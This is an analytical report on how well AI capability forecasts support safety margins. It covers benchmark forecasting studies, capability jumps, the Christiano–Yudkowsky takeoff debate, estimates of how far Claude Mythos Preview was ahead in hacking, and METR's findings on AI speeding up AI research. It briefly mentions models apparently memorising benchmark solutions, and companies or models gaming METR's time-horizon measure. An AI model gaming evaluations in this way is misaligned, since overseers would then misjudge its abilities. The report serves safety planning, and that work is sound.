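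The forecaster's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve that predicts scores from loss. The curve had an advantage because Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. The forecaster's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, since 77.6% of the actual scores fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%. It correctly predicted which of two training runs would end with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curve.

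Scores on these tasks don't vary much, so even a crude forecast would have a small error. On the ten benchmarks for which Hu and colleagues give separate results, always guessing the average score from past runs would be off by only about 5.5 points. The method's error of two points is roughly two thirds smaller. About 90% of its improvement over the curve came from following each task's own score over time, and the rest came from the token probabilities, so it too works best when the score has already begun to move.

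### Forecasting the best that anyone achieves

Safety teams usually care more about the best performance people can get from a model than about typical performance. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried to forecast this upper limit. They collected the scores of about 5,000 existing models on six benchmarks and tested more than 2,000 others. For each amount of computing power used in pre-training, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed after all further training.

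An S-shaped curve described the boundary well. At $10^{24}$ FLOPs, for example, the curve gave a best achievable score of 83% on an instruction-following test and 54% on the hardest problems in a competition maths benchmark. Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

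Further training affected the benchmarks very differently. On a test that relies heavily on knowledge, models that had only been pre-trained were already near the boundary. In maths and instruction-following they were far below it, so someone who tested only these models would have badly underestimated what they could do after further training.

The boundary also moved most in maths. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the best achievable score on the hardest maths problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. A forecast based on computing power alone would have missed this rise, because developers had found better ways to train models. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new type of training method could raise the boundary for other tasks too, and suggest checking for this by counting how many new models exceed the old boundary.

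The stability of the other four benchmarks offers limited reassurance, because each check extended only about three months ahead and covered only amounts of computing power that the earlier models had already used. Also, a boundary that by design excludes the top 2% leaves out about 48 models in a group of 2,400, and those may be the ones that matter for a dangerous ability.

### Signals before the ability appears

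A safety team would benefit most from forecasts about tasks that current models can't do at all. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked if models that do no better than guessing on a task can be used to predict whether the next, larger model will do better.

Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task, makes the ability to do that task appear at a smaller scale. A developer can fine-tune small models on different amounts of data, see how the scale at which the ability appears shifts, and fit a curve to estimate that scale for a model without fine-tuning. The researchers tried this on four benchmarks where they already knew that large models succeed, including MMLU and GSM8K. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as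 much computing power would have the ability.

Four times the computing power is a small increase. GPT-3's largest version took about 13 times as much as the one with 13 billion parameters, and PaLM needed about eight times as much as GPT-3 before it could do Word in Context. Fine-tuning still has a second use for safety, because if a small model can learn a dangerous task from a few examples, anyone who can fine-tune that model can already give it that ability, whatever happens at the next scale. The drawback is that somebody has to collect examples of the dangerous task and train a model on them.

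In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) look for an early signal that requires no extra training. They show the model a solution written by an expert, in practice usually a stronger AI, and record how well the model predicts each next token. A model can show partial understanding this way before it gets any final answer right, just as a student who can't solve a problem may still recognise a sensible next line in someone else's solution. Patel and colleagues calculate 80 measures from the model's predictions, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses.

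They first used these measures to rank 18 models on difficult reasoning tests that they had not used to choose the measures. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on ordinary web text. They then used measurements from early in the training of one 7-billion-parameter model to forecast its final scores on ten easier benchmarks, about 18 times further into training. The average error was 2.4 points, less than half that of forecasts based on loss or computing power.

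Results varied considerably around the average. The new method was the most accurate on five of the ten benchmarks, but on one it was off by 6.9 points where a simple curve based on computing power was almost exactly right. No single measure worked best on every benchmark, so a forecaster has to choose one using data from earlier in the run. A model that reads an expert's solution also never has to work from its own mistakes, and how it handles those may decide whether it succeeds on a long task.

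### How far the results reach

| Study | What it forecasts | How far ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | Whether a task rises above chance | Up to 4 times the computing power | Correct in some cases |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores of larger models | Up to 6.7 times | Off by 2.0 points on average |
| Hu and colleagues | Scores later in a training run | From the first 20% of the run | Off by 1.99 points on average |
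| Zhang and colleagues | Best scores for a given amount of computing power | About three months, with no increase in computing power | Stable on four of six benchmarks |
| Patel and colleagues | Final scores of one model | About 18 times, within one run | Off by 2.4 points on average |

These results support premise 1 for familiar tests, when the training recipe stays the same and the ability is already visible. An error of two or three points would hardly matter to a company with a reasonable safety margin. But several of the forecasts begin only after the expensive run has started.

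The models are also small. The largest run by Krajewski and colleagues used about $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, roughly an eighth of what GPT-3 took in 2020. This may be a limit of public research more than of the methods. Leading companies can repeat such experiments with far larger models, and OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score covered a thousandfold increase in compute. But outsiders can't check how accurate private forecasts are, and a company has little reason to publish the ones that failed.

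The choice of tests is a more serious limit. Most of these benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, short maths problems or small programs. A multiple-choice exam about dangerous biology would probably be about as predictable as one about ordinary biology, because both are scored in the same way. There is much less reason to expect similar predictability for a task in which a model works alone for hours, uses tools and recovers from its errors. None of the five studies forecast performance on such a task. Hu and colleagues covered only classification, and Patel and colleagues say that they did not test agents. They also observe that existing methods work worst where testing is expensive or small models all fail, which is where forecasts would be most valuable.

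Changes to the training recipe also make predictions less reliable, as the maths scores in Zhang and colleagues' data show. Krajewski and colleagues likewise warn that training after pre-training can change the scores their law predicts.

All of these methods also need someone to choose a task and write a test for it. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that a model accepts any text as input, so even its developers may not know most of what it can do until someone tries it. One company fine-tuned GPT-3 to run a fantasy role-playing game called AI Dungeon. Players found inputs that made it discuss any subject, which gave them general access to GPT-3. Even a perfect forecast of how well the model would tell fantasy stories could have missed this.

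## Jumps in capability and changes in the rate of progress

Premise 2 holds that a new system's abilities will not jump further than the safety margin allows. People often confuse such a jump with emergence, which is a sharp rise in an ability as scale increases. GPT-3's addition scores rose steeply between the 13-billion-parameter version and the largest one, but OpenAI built all the versions at about the same time, so the rise occurred across model sizes rather than over time. An emergent ability arrives suddenly in practice only if developers scale up their models quickly.

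A jump is progress well above the earlier trend over time. As an invented example, suppose the best models' score on some index has risen by 15 points a year, and a new model scores 6 points above that trend line. If its successors improve at the old pace, they stay 6 points above the old line, and the new model was a jump. If there is no jump but the pace doubles to 30 points a year, the slope of the trend has changed. The best model is then only about 1 point above the old line after a month, but 15 points above it after a year, and the gap keeps growing.

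After a one-time jump in capability, developers can correct their forecasts once and then plan as before. But if the rate of progress increases, forecasts based on the old trend will be too low by a growing margin. When the first unusually good model appears, developers can't tell which has happened.

### Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

To compare jumps in different technologies, researchers work out how many years of earlier progress each one was worth:

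$$J = \frac{\text{actual level} - \text{level expected from the trend}}{\text{progress per year on the earlier trend}}.$$

In the invented example, $J = 6/15 = 0.4$ years, or about five months.

The research group AI Impacts used this measure to look for jumps in 37 historical technological trends (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate all at once, and another five brought between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 departed from the trend by at least ten years, but the earlier trend was too unclear for Grace to call the departure remarkable. The group had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts (2015) treats the count as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

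The standard example of a jump in capability is the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per kilogram rose from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times that of TNT. If explosives had kept improving fourfold every thousand years, reaching that level would have taken roughly another 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* puts the jump at about 7,000 years. It also notes that nuclear weapons did not clearly give more explosive power for the money, so by that measure there may have been no jump.

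The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers fit to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace estimates that it was around 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing along a straight line or at a steady percentage. But British warships had been growing faster and faster, and if other ships followed the same curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

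Some jumps were foreseeable. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none of them could fly that far. The first one to cross non-stop, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners. In 1957, the first intercontinental missile cut the minimum time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours by aeroplane to 24 minutes. Grace thinks someone who tracked the speed and range of rockets could plausibly have predicted this, whereas the record for crossing the ocean showed no sign of it. A developer who tracks an AI system's success on each step of a long task has a similar advantage over one who tracks only whether it completes the task.

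In several cases the jump began a period of faster progress. In 1986 physicists found a new kind of superconductor that worked at about 30 degrees above absolute zero. A related material reached over 90 degrees the following year, and by 1988 the record was around 125.

### A smooth cause with an abrupt effect

A nuclear pile, the early form of reactor, shows how a small and gradual change can have a sudden effect. Let $k$ be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in its chain reaction leads to. Physicists raise $k$ gradually as they add material to the pile. As long as it is below 1, every chain dies out, and one starting neutron produces a total of

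$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

neutrons. This is 10 for $k = 0.9$ and 100 for $k = 0.99$. At $k = 1$ the pile becomes critical, which means that the reaction sustains itself. With $k = 1.01$, one neutron has become about 21,000 after a thousand generations, while with $k = 0.99$ practically nothing is left.

Physicists can anticipate this threshold by dividing 1 by the total number of neutrons. The result is $1-k$, which falls steadily to zero as $k$ rises to 1. But they need the formula to do this, and someone who knew only that the pile had never produced much power would expect its power to stay low.

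### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual progress

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which argues that AI will transform the world gradually enough for people to see it happening. Yudkowsky pointed out that there had been an almost critical nuclear pile before the first critical one, but only "one hour earlier".

Christiano argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. The slightly worse one would bring almost as much economic growth and military power, so the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that earlier systems have already changed. He makes this testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles within a single year.

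Humans look like a counterexample to gradual progress, because they have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees even though the two species' brains are fairly similar. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, and that a quality can change very quickly when nothing is selecting for it. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily.

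Yudkowsky grants that every powerful system will have had forerunners but denies that their effects must have been proportionate. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these were not just 80% slower versions of it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained only a little new technology and still broke the trend in Go. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day has little effect on the world if approval takes most of the time anyway. Comparing humans with chimpanzees, Yudkowsky argues that evolution added a great many human abilities at once with few genetic changes. A design in which small changes add many abilities is therefore possible, and AI developers could come across one too.

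He expects the world economy to go on growing at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. If he is right, the period of rapid growth that Christiano expects will never come, and nobody could know this until it was too late. Ordinary growth so far is compatible with both views.

Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky is about how abilities turn into effects. Christiano's point about optimisation is strongest for abilities that developers measure and try to improve, which have mostly risen gradually. Yudkowsky's examples are mostly about effects, which can stay small until an ability passes some threshold. Premise 2 could be true of abilities even if Yudkowsky is right about effects, but developers would then have to know where the dangerous threshold lies and set the safety margin well below it.

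### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test case for such disputes because several groups have tried to measure how far it was above the trend. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at hacking.

A single benchmark is a poor way to track progress over several years, since the best models eventually reach the top score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, developed by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It applies a standard formula for modeling test scores, $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$, to whole benchmarks, using the values of each model's ability $\theta$ and each benchmark's difficulty $b$ and steepness $a$ that best fit all the known scores. Models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared, as long as other models' scores connect those benchmarks.

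Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2 (these numbers are invented too). A model with an ability of 150 scores 50%, and one with 155 scores 73%. But models with abilities of 165 and 170 score 95% and 98%, so the same 5-point difference in ability raises the score by only 3 percentage points. A few faulty questions would be enough to hide that difference. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated.

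Anthropic built its own version of the index, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, it fitted one straight line to its best models before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three dates and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

Anthropic lists several reasons for caution. The trend line is fitted to only a few models. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has a wide margin of error. The company was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to the model's strengths. It also did not know whether later models would continue the steeper trend.

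A single jump can produce ratios like these without any lasting change in pace. If the jump is worth $J$ months of earlier progress and the later line covers $w$ months, the later slope is about

$$1 + \frac{J}{w}$$

times the earlier one. For a jump of five months, this gives 3.5 if the later line covers two months, 2 if it covers five months and 1.4 if it covers a year. The highest ratio came from a break at Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two months before Mythos Preview.

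Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later. By Anthropic's figures, it was only about 1 point above the old trend, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead at the old pace of 13.6 points a year. This made a single jump look more likely, but Opus 4.7 was the weaker of the two models, so its result was not a measure of how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

### Why Anthropic credited its researchers

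If AI had done much of the work behind Mythos Preview, the model's gains might have been the start of a feedback loop. Anthropic concluded that they were not. The people involved told it in interviews that they had made the main advances without significant help from the AI models then available. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details are confidential.

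The company also asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, and the average answer was about four times. Anthropic estimated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Staff had also reported several major research contributions by the model in its first weeks of use, but on closer inspection these turned out to be smaller than they first seemed, or different. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

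### Months ahead in computer security

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI examined the model's hacking ability separately. It distinguished finding weaknesses in software from developing exploits, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. It then combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

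*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, gave a much lower estimate, putting Mythos Preview less than a month ahead in computer security and slightly behind GPT-5.5.

| Estimate | What it covers | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How good is Mythos?*, from Anthropic's index | General ability, compared with Anthropic's models only | 5 to 7 months ahead | not given |
| *How good is Mythos?*, from public benchmarks | General ability, compared with all companies' models | 1 to 2 months | not given |
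| *How good is Mythos?* | Computer security | 0.75 months | 1.36 months |
| Epoch AI | Mostly exploit development | 7 months | 3 months |

The general estimates differ mainly because other companies had been ahead of Anthropic in some areas, so catching up with them was a jump relative to Anthropic's own trend but not the industry's. The May analysis also notes that it dated other models by their general release but Mythos Preview by its announcement, which makes Mythos Preview seem to have arrived somewhat earlier than it did.

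The gap in computer security has other causes. Some testers had used an early snapshot of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, rather than the much stronger version that partners received in April. Many of the first benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so they could not distinguish the two models. Harder ones came out before Epoch AI did its analysis. In May, no model was known to have completed the harder of the UK AI Security Institute's two simulated networks. The April version has since completed it in three of ten attempts and is the only model to have done so. The later, larger estimate is therefore better for exploit development, although an interval of 3 to 13 months is very wide.

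Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding weaknesses. Reports of serious weaknesses from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same weaknesses if anyone had spent as much on them. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness. It may mainly be better at avoiding false alarms and judging which weaknesses are serious.

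The conversion into months can also mislead. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Mythos Preview was ten months ahead of the trend, mostly because scores had barely moved for almost a year. Dividing by such a slow rate turns a moderate gain into a large jump. OpenAI had also found in February that at least 16% of the benchmark's problems were faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and no others would score at most about 84%, but Mythos Preview scored 94%. *How good is Mythos?* suggests that the model had memorised some solutions.

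### When AI speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added evidence about the rate of progress, drawing on confidential data that included the scores of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the assessment's main figures. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

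METR found that progress on Anthropic's index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The factor was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The difference may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

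The unreleased models help distinguish a jump from a change in slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in slope, but that the internal models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fit the data quite well. Mythos Preview was therefore probably both a jump and part of a faster trend, though nobody could have established this in April from that model alone.

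METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

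The forum writer nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation that month in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The trend for the best models had already become about twice as steep in 2024, when companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. That change came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. The trend for Anthropic's models steepened by a similar factor only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. A change in training method like this happens once, whereas help from AI could grow as the AI improves. METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025 is compatible with both explanations, which differ over why the pace has stayed high since then.

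### How much help a doubled pace requires

If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) works this out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Let these contribute $g_c$ and $g_m$ to the yearly rate of progress. If only the methods speed up, by a factor $r$, the total pace doubles when

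$$g_c + r\,g_m = 2(g_c + g_m), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = 2 + \frac{g_c}{g_m}.$$

This gives 3 if the two contribute equally and 2.5 if methods contribute twice as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that computing power matters as much as labour, so the rate at which researchers find methods grows with the square root of their labour. Finding methods 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

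The same formula fits Anthropic's conclusion in April. Four times the labour would have made the search for methods twice as fast and overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast. But Anthropic estimated then that doubling the pace would take a gain of around 40-fold, and by that standard a 12-fold gain is still far too small. Whether a 12-fold gain would double the pace depends largely on how much a shortage of computing power holds back research.

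Any such feedback resembles the nuclear pile. As a rough illustration, suppose that each month of human progress leads to AI help that adds another $k$ months of progress, which in turn adds $k^2$ more, and so on. Progress is then $1/(1-k)$ times as fast as it would be without AI. A doubled pace corresponds to $k = 0.5$. Raising $k$ to 0.75 would double the pace again, and at $k = 1$ the series has no finite sum. Real research would also be limited by factors such as the supply of chips, and $k$ would fall as ideas got harder to find. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

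Developers can also be slow to notice a change in the rate of progress. In the invented example at the start, the new line takes four months to rise 5 points above the old one, and a gap of that size is within the error of many such scores. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

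### How large a jump premise 2 can tolerate

Let $M$ be a developer's safety margin, measured in months of progress at the old pace. Suppose the developer tests its best model every $I$ months, progress is $r$ times as fast as before, and the test result could be too low by $E$ months. In the worst case the model has only just stayed below the trigger for precautions in one test, and by the next one it has gained $rI$ months plus any jump $J$. It is still below the dangerous level if

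$$J < M - rI - E.$$

Take a margin of 12 months, a test every three months and a possible error of two months.

| Pace compared with the old trend | Progress between tests, in months of the old trend | Largest jump the margin can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 months |
| 1.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 months |
| 2 | 6 | 4 months |
| 3 | 9 | 1 month |

A developer who did not know that the pace had doubled would think the margin could cover a jump of seven months, when it could cover only four. Four months would still cover the one or two months by which Mythos Preview was ahead in general ability, but not the seven months by which it was ahead in exploit development. A margin based on a general index can therefore be too small for the ability that makes a model dangerous.

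At double the old pace, the developer would need a margin of more than 15 months to absorb a seven-month jump, and more than 21 months to absorb a 13-month jump, the upper end of Epoch AI's interval. In the second case, it would have to take precautions against abilities that the old trend would not have brought for almost two years. No practical margin would absorb a jump like the one from chemical to nuclear explosives. Premise 2 depends on such jumps being rare, or on someone understanding the mechanism well enough to predict them, as physicists can with a nuclear pile.

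Testing more often is less of a burden than keeping a larger margin. When progress is twice as fast as before, monthly tests allow a margin of 12 months to absorb a jump of eight months instead of four. This works only if the developer also tests models during training, because the whole jump can happen between one release and the next.

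## The track record of capability forecasts

A safety margin depends on a forecast of how fast abilities will grow, and forecasters have made enough public predictions about AI for people to check their accuracy. Suppose a forecast gives a score of 60% for December. It is wrong in size if the December score is 80%, and wrong in timing if models reach 60% in August. These are often two ways of describing the same mistake, but the timing error shows how much preparation time a developer lost. Forecasters who give probabilities can also be poorly calibrated, which means events they call 70% likely happen much more or much less than 70% of the time.

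### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked people to predict what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the answers from 421 people. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They probably expected faster progress as a group than almost anyone else in the world.

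| Benchmark | Subject | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Computer-security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
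| FrontierMath | Extremely hard maths problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five median forecasts were almost exactly right. The largest error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Some forecasters had called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from earlier scores. Others wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because these would draw attention to their models' hacking ability.

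The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions held the scores down, but OpenAI found that at least 16% of the problems are faulty. A model that solved only the sound problems would score at most about 84%, so the error may be due more to faults in the test than to forecasters misjudging the models.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimate was 60% for computer security, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The medians had an average squared error of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. This is weak evidence of poor calibration, because if the three probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent,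 all three would still have happened about 12% of the time.

The forecast about weapons failed even though Epoch AI thinks many forecasters were right to doubt that a model could invent a truly new threat. OpenAI's threshold also covered substantial help for people with only basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have reached it that way. In another study Epoch AI mentions, biology experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) also drastically underestimated such help.

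The group made its largest errors on questions about the wider world. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined yearly revenue of $16 billion by December 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion, so the forecast was too low by almost half. Revenue had been about $6.4 billion a year earlier. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, it passed $16 billion after about seven months, roughly five months earlier than forecast. The group overestimated how many Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the actual share was about 0.6%.

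People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well in the survey as people who expected them later. A year of results therefore does little to show which group is right about the long run.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky were looking for a question on which their views about gradual progress differed. They each estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by 2025. Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

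Yudkowsky's forecast was better, although he hadn't called the event likely either. He gave the result at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. A single event can't justify a stronger preference. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%, and neither model solved it.

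AI's 2025 gold medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad was much easier to predict a year ahead than in 2021. In July 2024, DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, though they needed up to three days for some problems. The 2025 models relied on reinforcement learning to produce long written reasoning, and forecasters in 2021 had no trend for that method to extrapolate.

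### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured in human working time, and the scale has no fixed top score.

The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and a program can check the answers. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an estimate. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR checks for cheating before counting the successes.

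METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results:

$$P(t) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big).$$

Here $P$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness. A model with a horizon of 4 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.7 (an invented figure) would succeed on half of 4-hour tasks, 33% of 8-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. It would succeed on 80% of 1-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be one hour.

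The horizon measures how difficult tasks are by how long they take people, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success on a particular task of that length can be far from 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

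Each estimate depends on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that METR's original set had only 14 tasks in that range. The task topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. A commenter added that Claude Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's horizon, although their average scores were 75% and 70%. A METR employee replied that fitting other curves gives the same exponential trend. The employee thinks the trend arises because task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' average scores rise at a steady rate.

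### From seven months to four

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The following January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

| Models included | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
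| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With the new tasks, the doubling time since 2023 is a little over four months. The choice of tasks accounts for part of the change. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

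The human times are another source of doubt, because METR treats them as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

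Equal steps on METR's scale may also not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as difficult for AI as 30-minute tasks, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes, so some of the rapid growth after 2023 came from this easier range. But growth did not slow once models passed 30 minutes.

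Some people who expected faster progress were wrong. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls seeing reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon less than a third as long.

### What a wrong doubling time costs

If a horizon doubles every $T$ months, the time it takes to grow from $h_0$ to $h_1$ is

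$$T \log_2\!\left(\frac{h_1}{h_0}\right).$$

Going from 1 hour to 16 hours takes four doublings, which is 28 months if the doubling time $T$ is 7 months and 16 months if it is 4. If a company needs its safeguards ready when a model reaches 16 hours, and plans with the old 7-month doubling time when the true one is 4, the model will arrive a year before the safeguards. Each further doubling adds three months to the gap.

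The company may not notice its mistake in time. After eight months the true horizon is 4 hours, while the old rate would give 2.2 hours. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from roughly half the estimate to more than double it. An interval of the same proportions around an estimate of 4 hours would start at about 2.2 hours, so the old rate would still just fit the measurement. By then the company has eight months left but believes it has 20.

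Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour in early 2025. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, they would have reached about 4 hours by April 2026 and 16 hours by the middle of 2027. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and METR estimated that an early version had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The 4-hour forecast is below the bottom of that interval.

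### A forecast for December that looked too low by March

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews a prediction that Cotra, who had finished third in the AI Digest survey, made seven weeks earlier. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance to a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours, but she raised her median in case progress had sped up.

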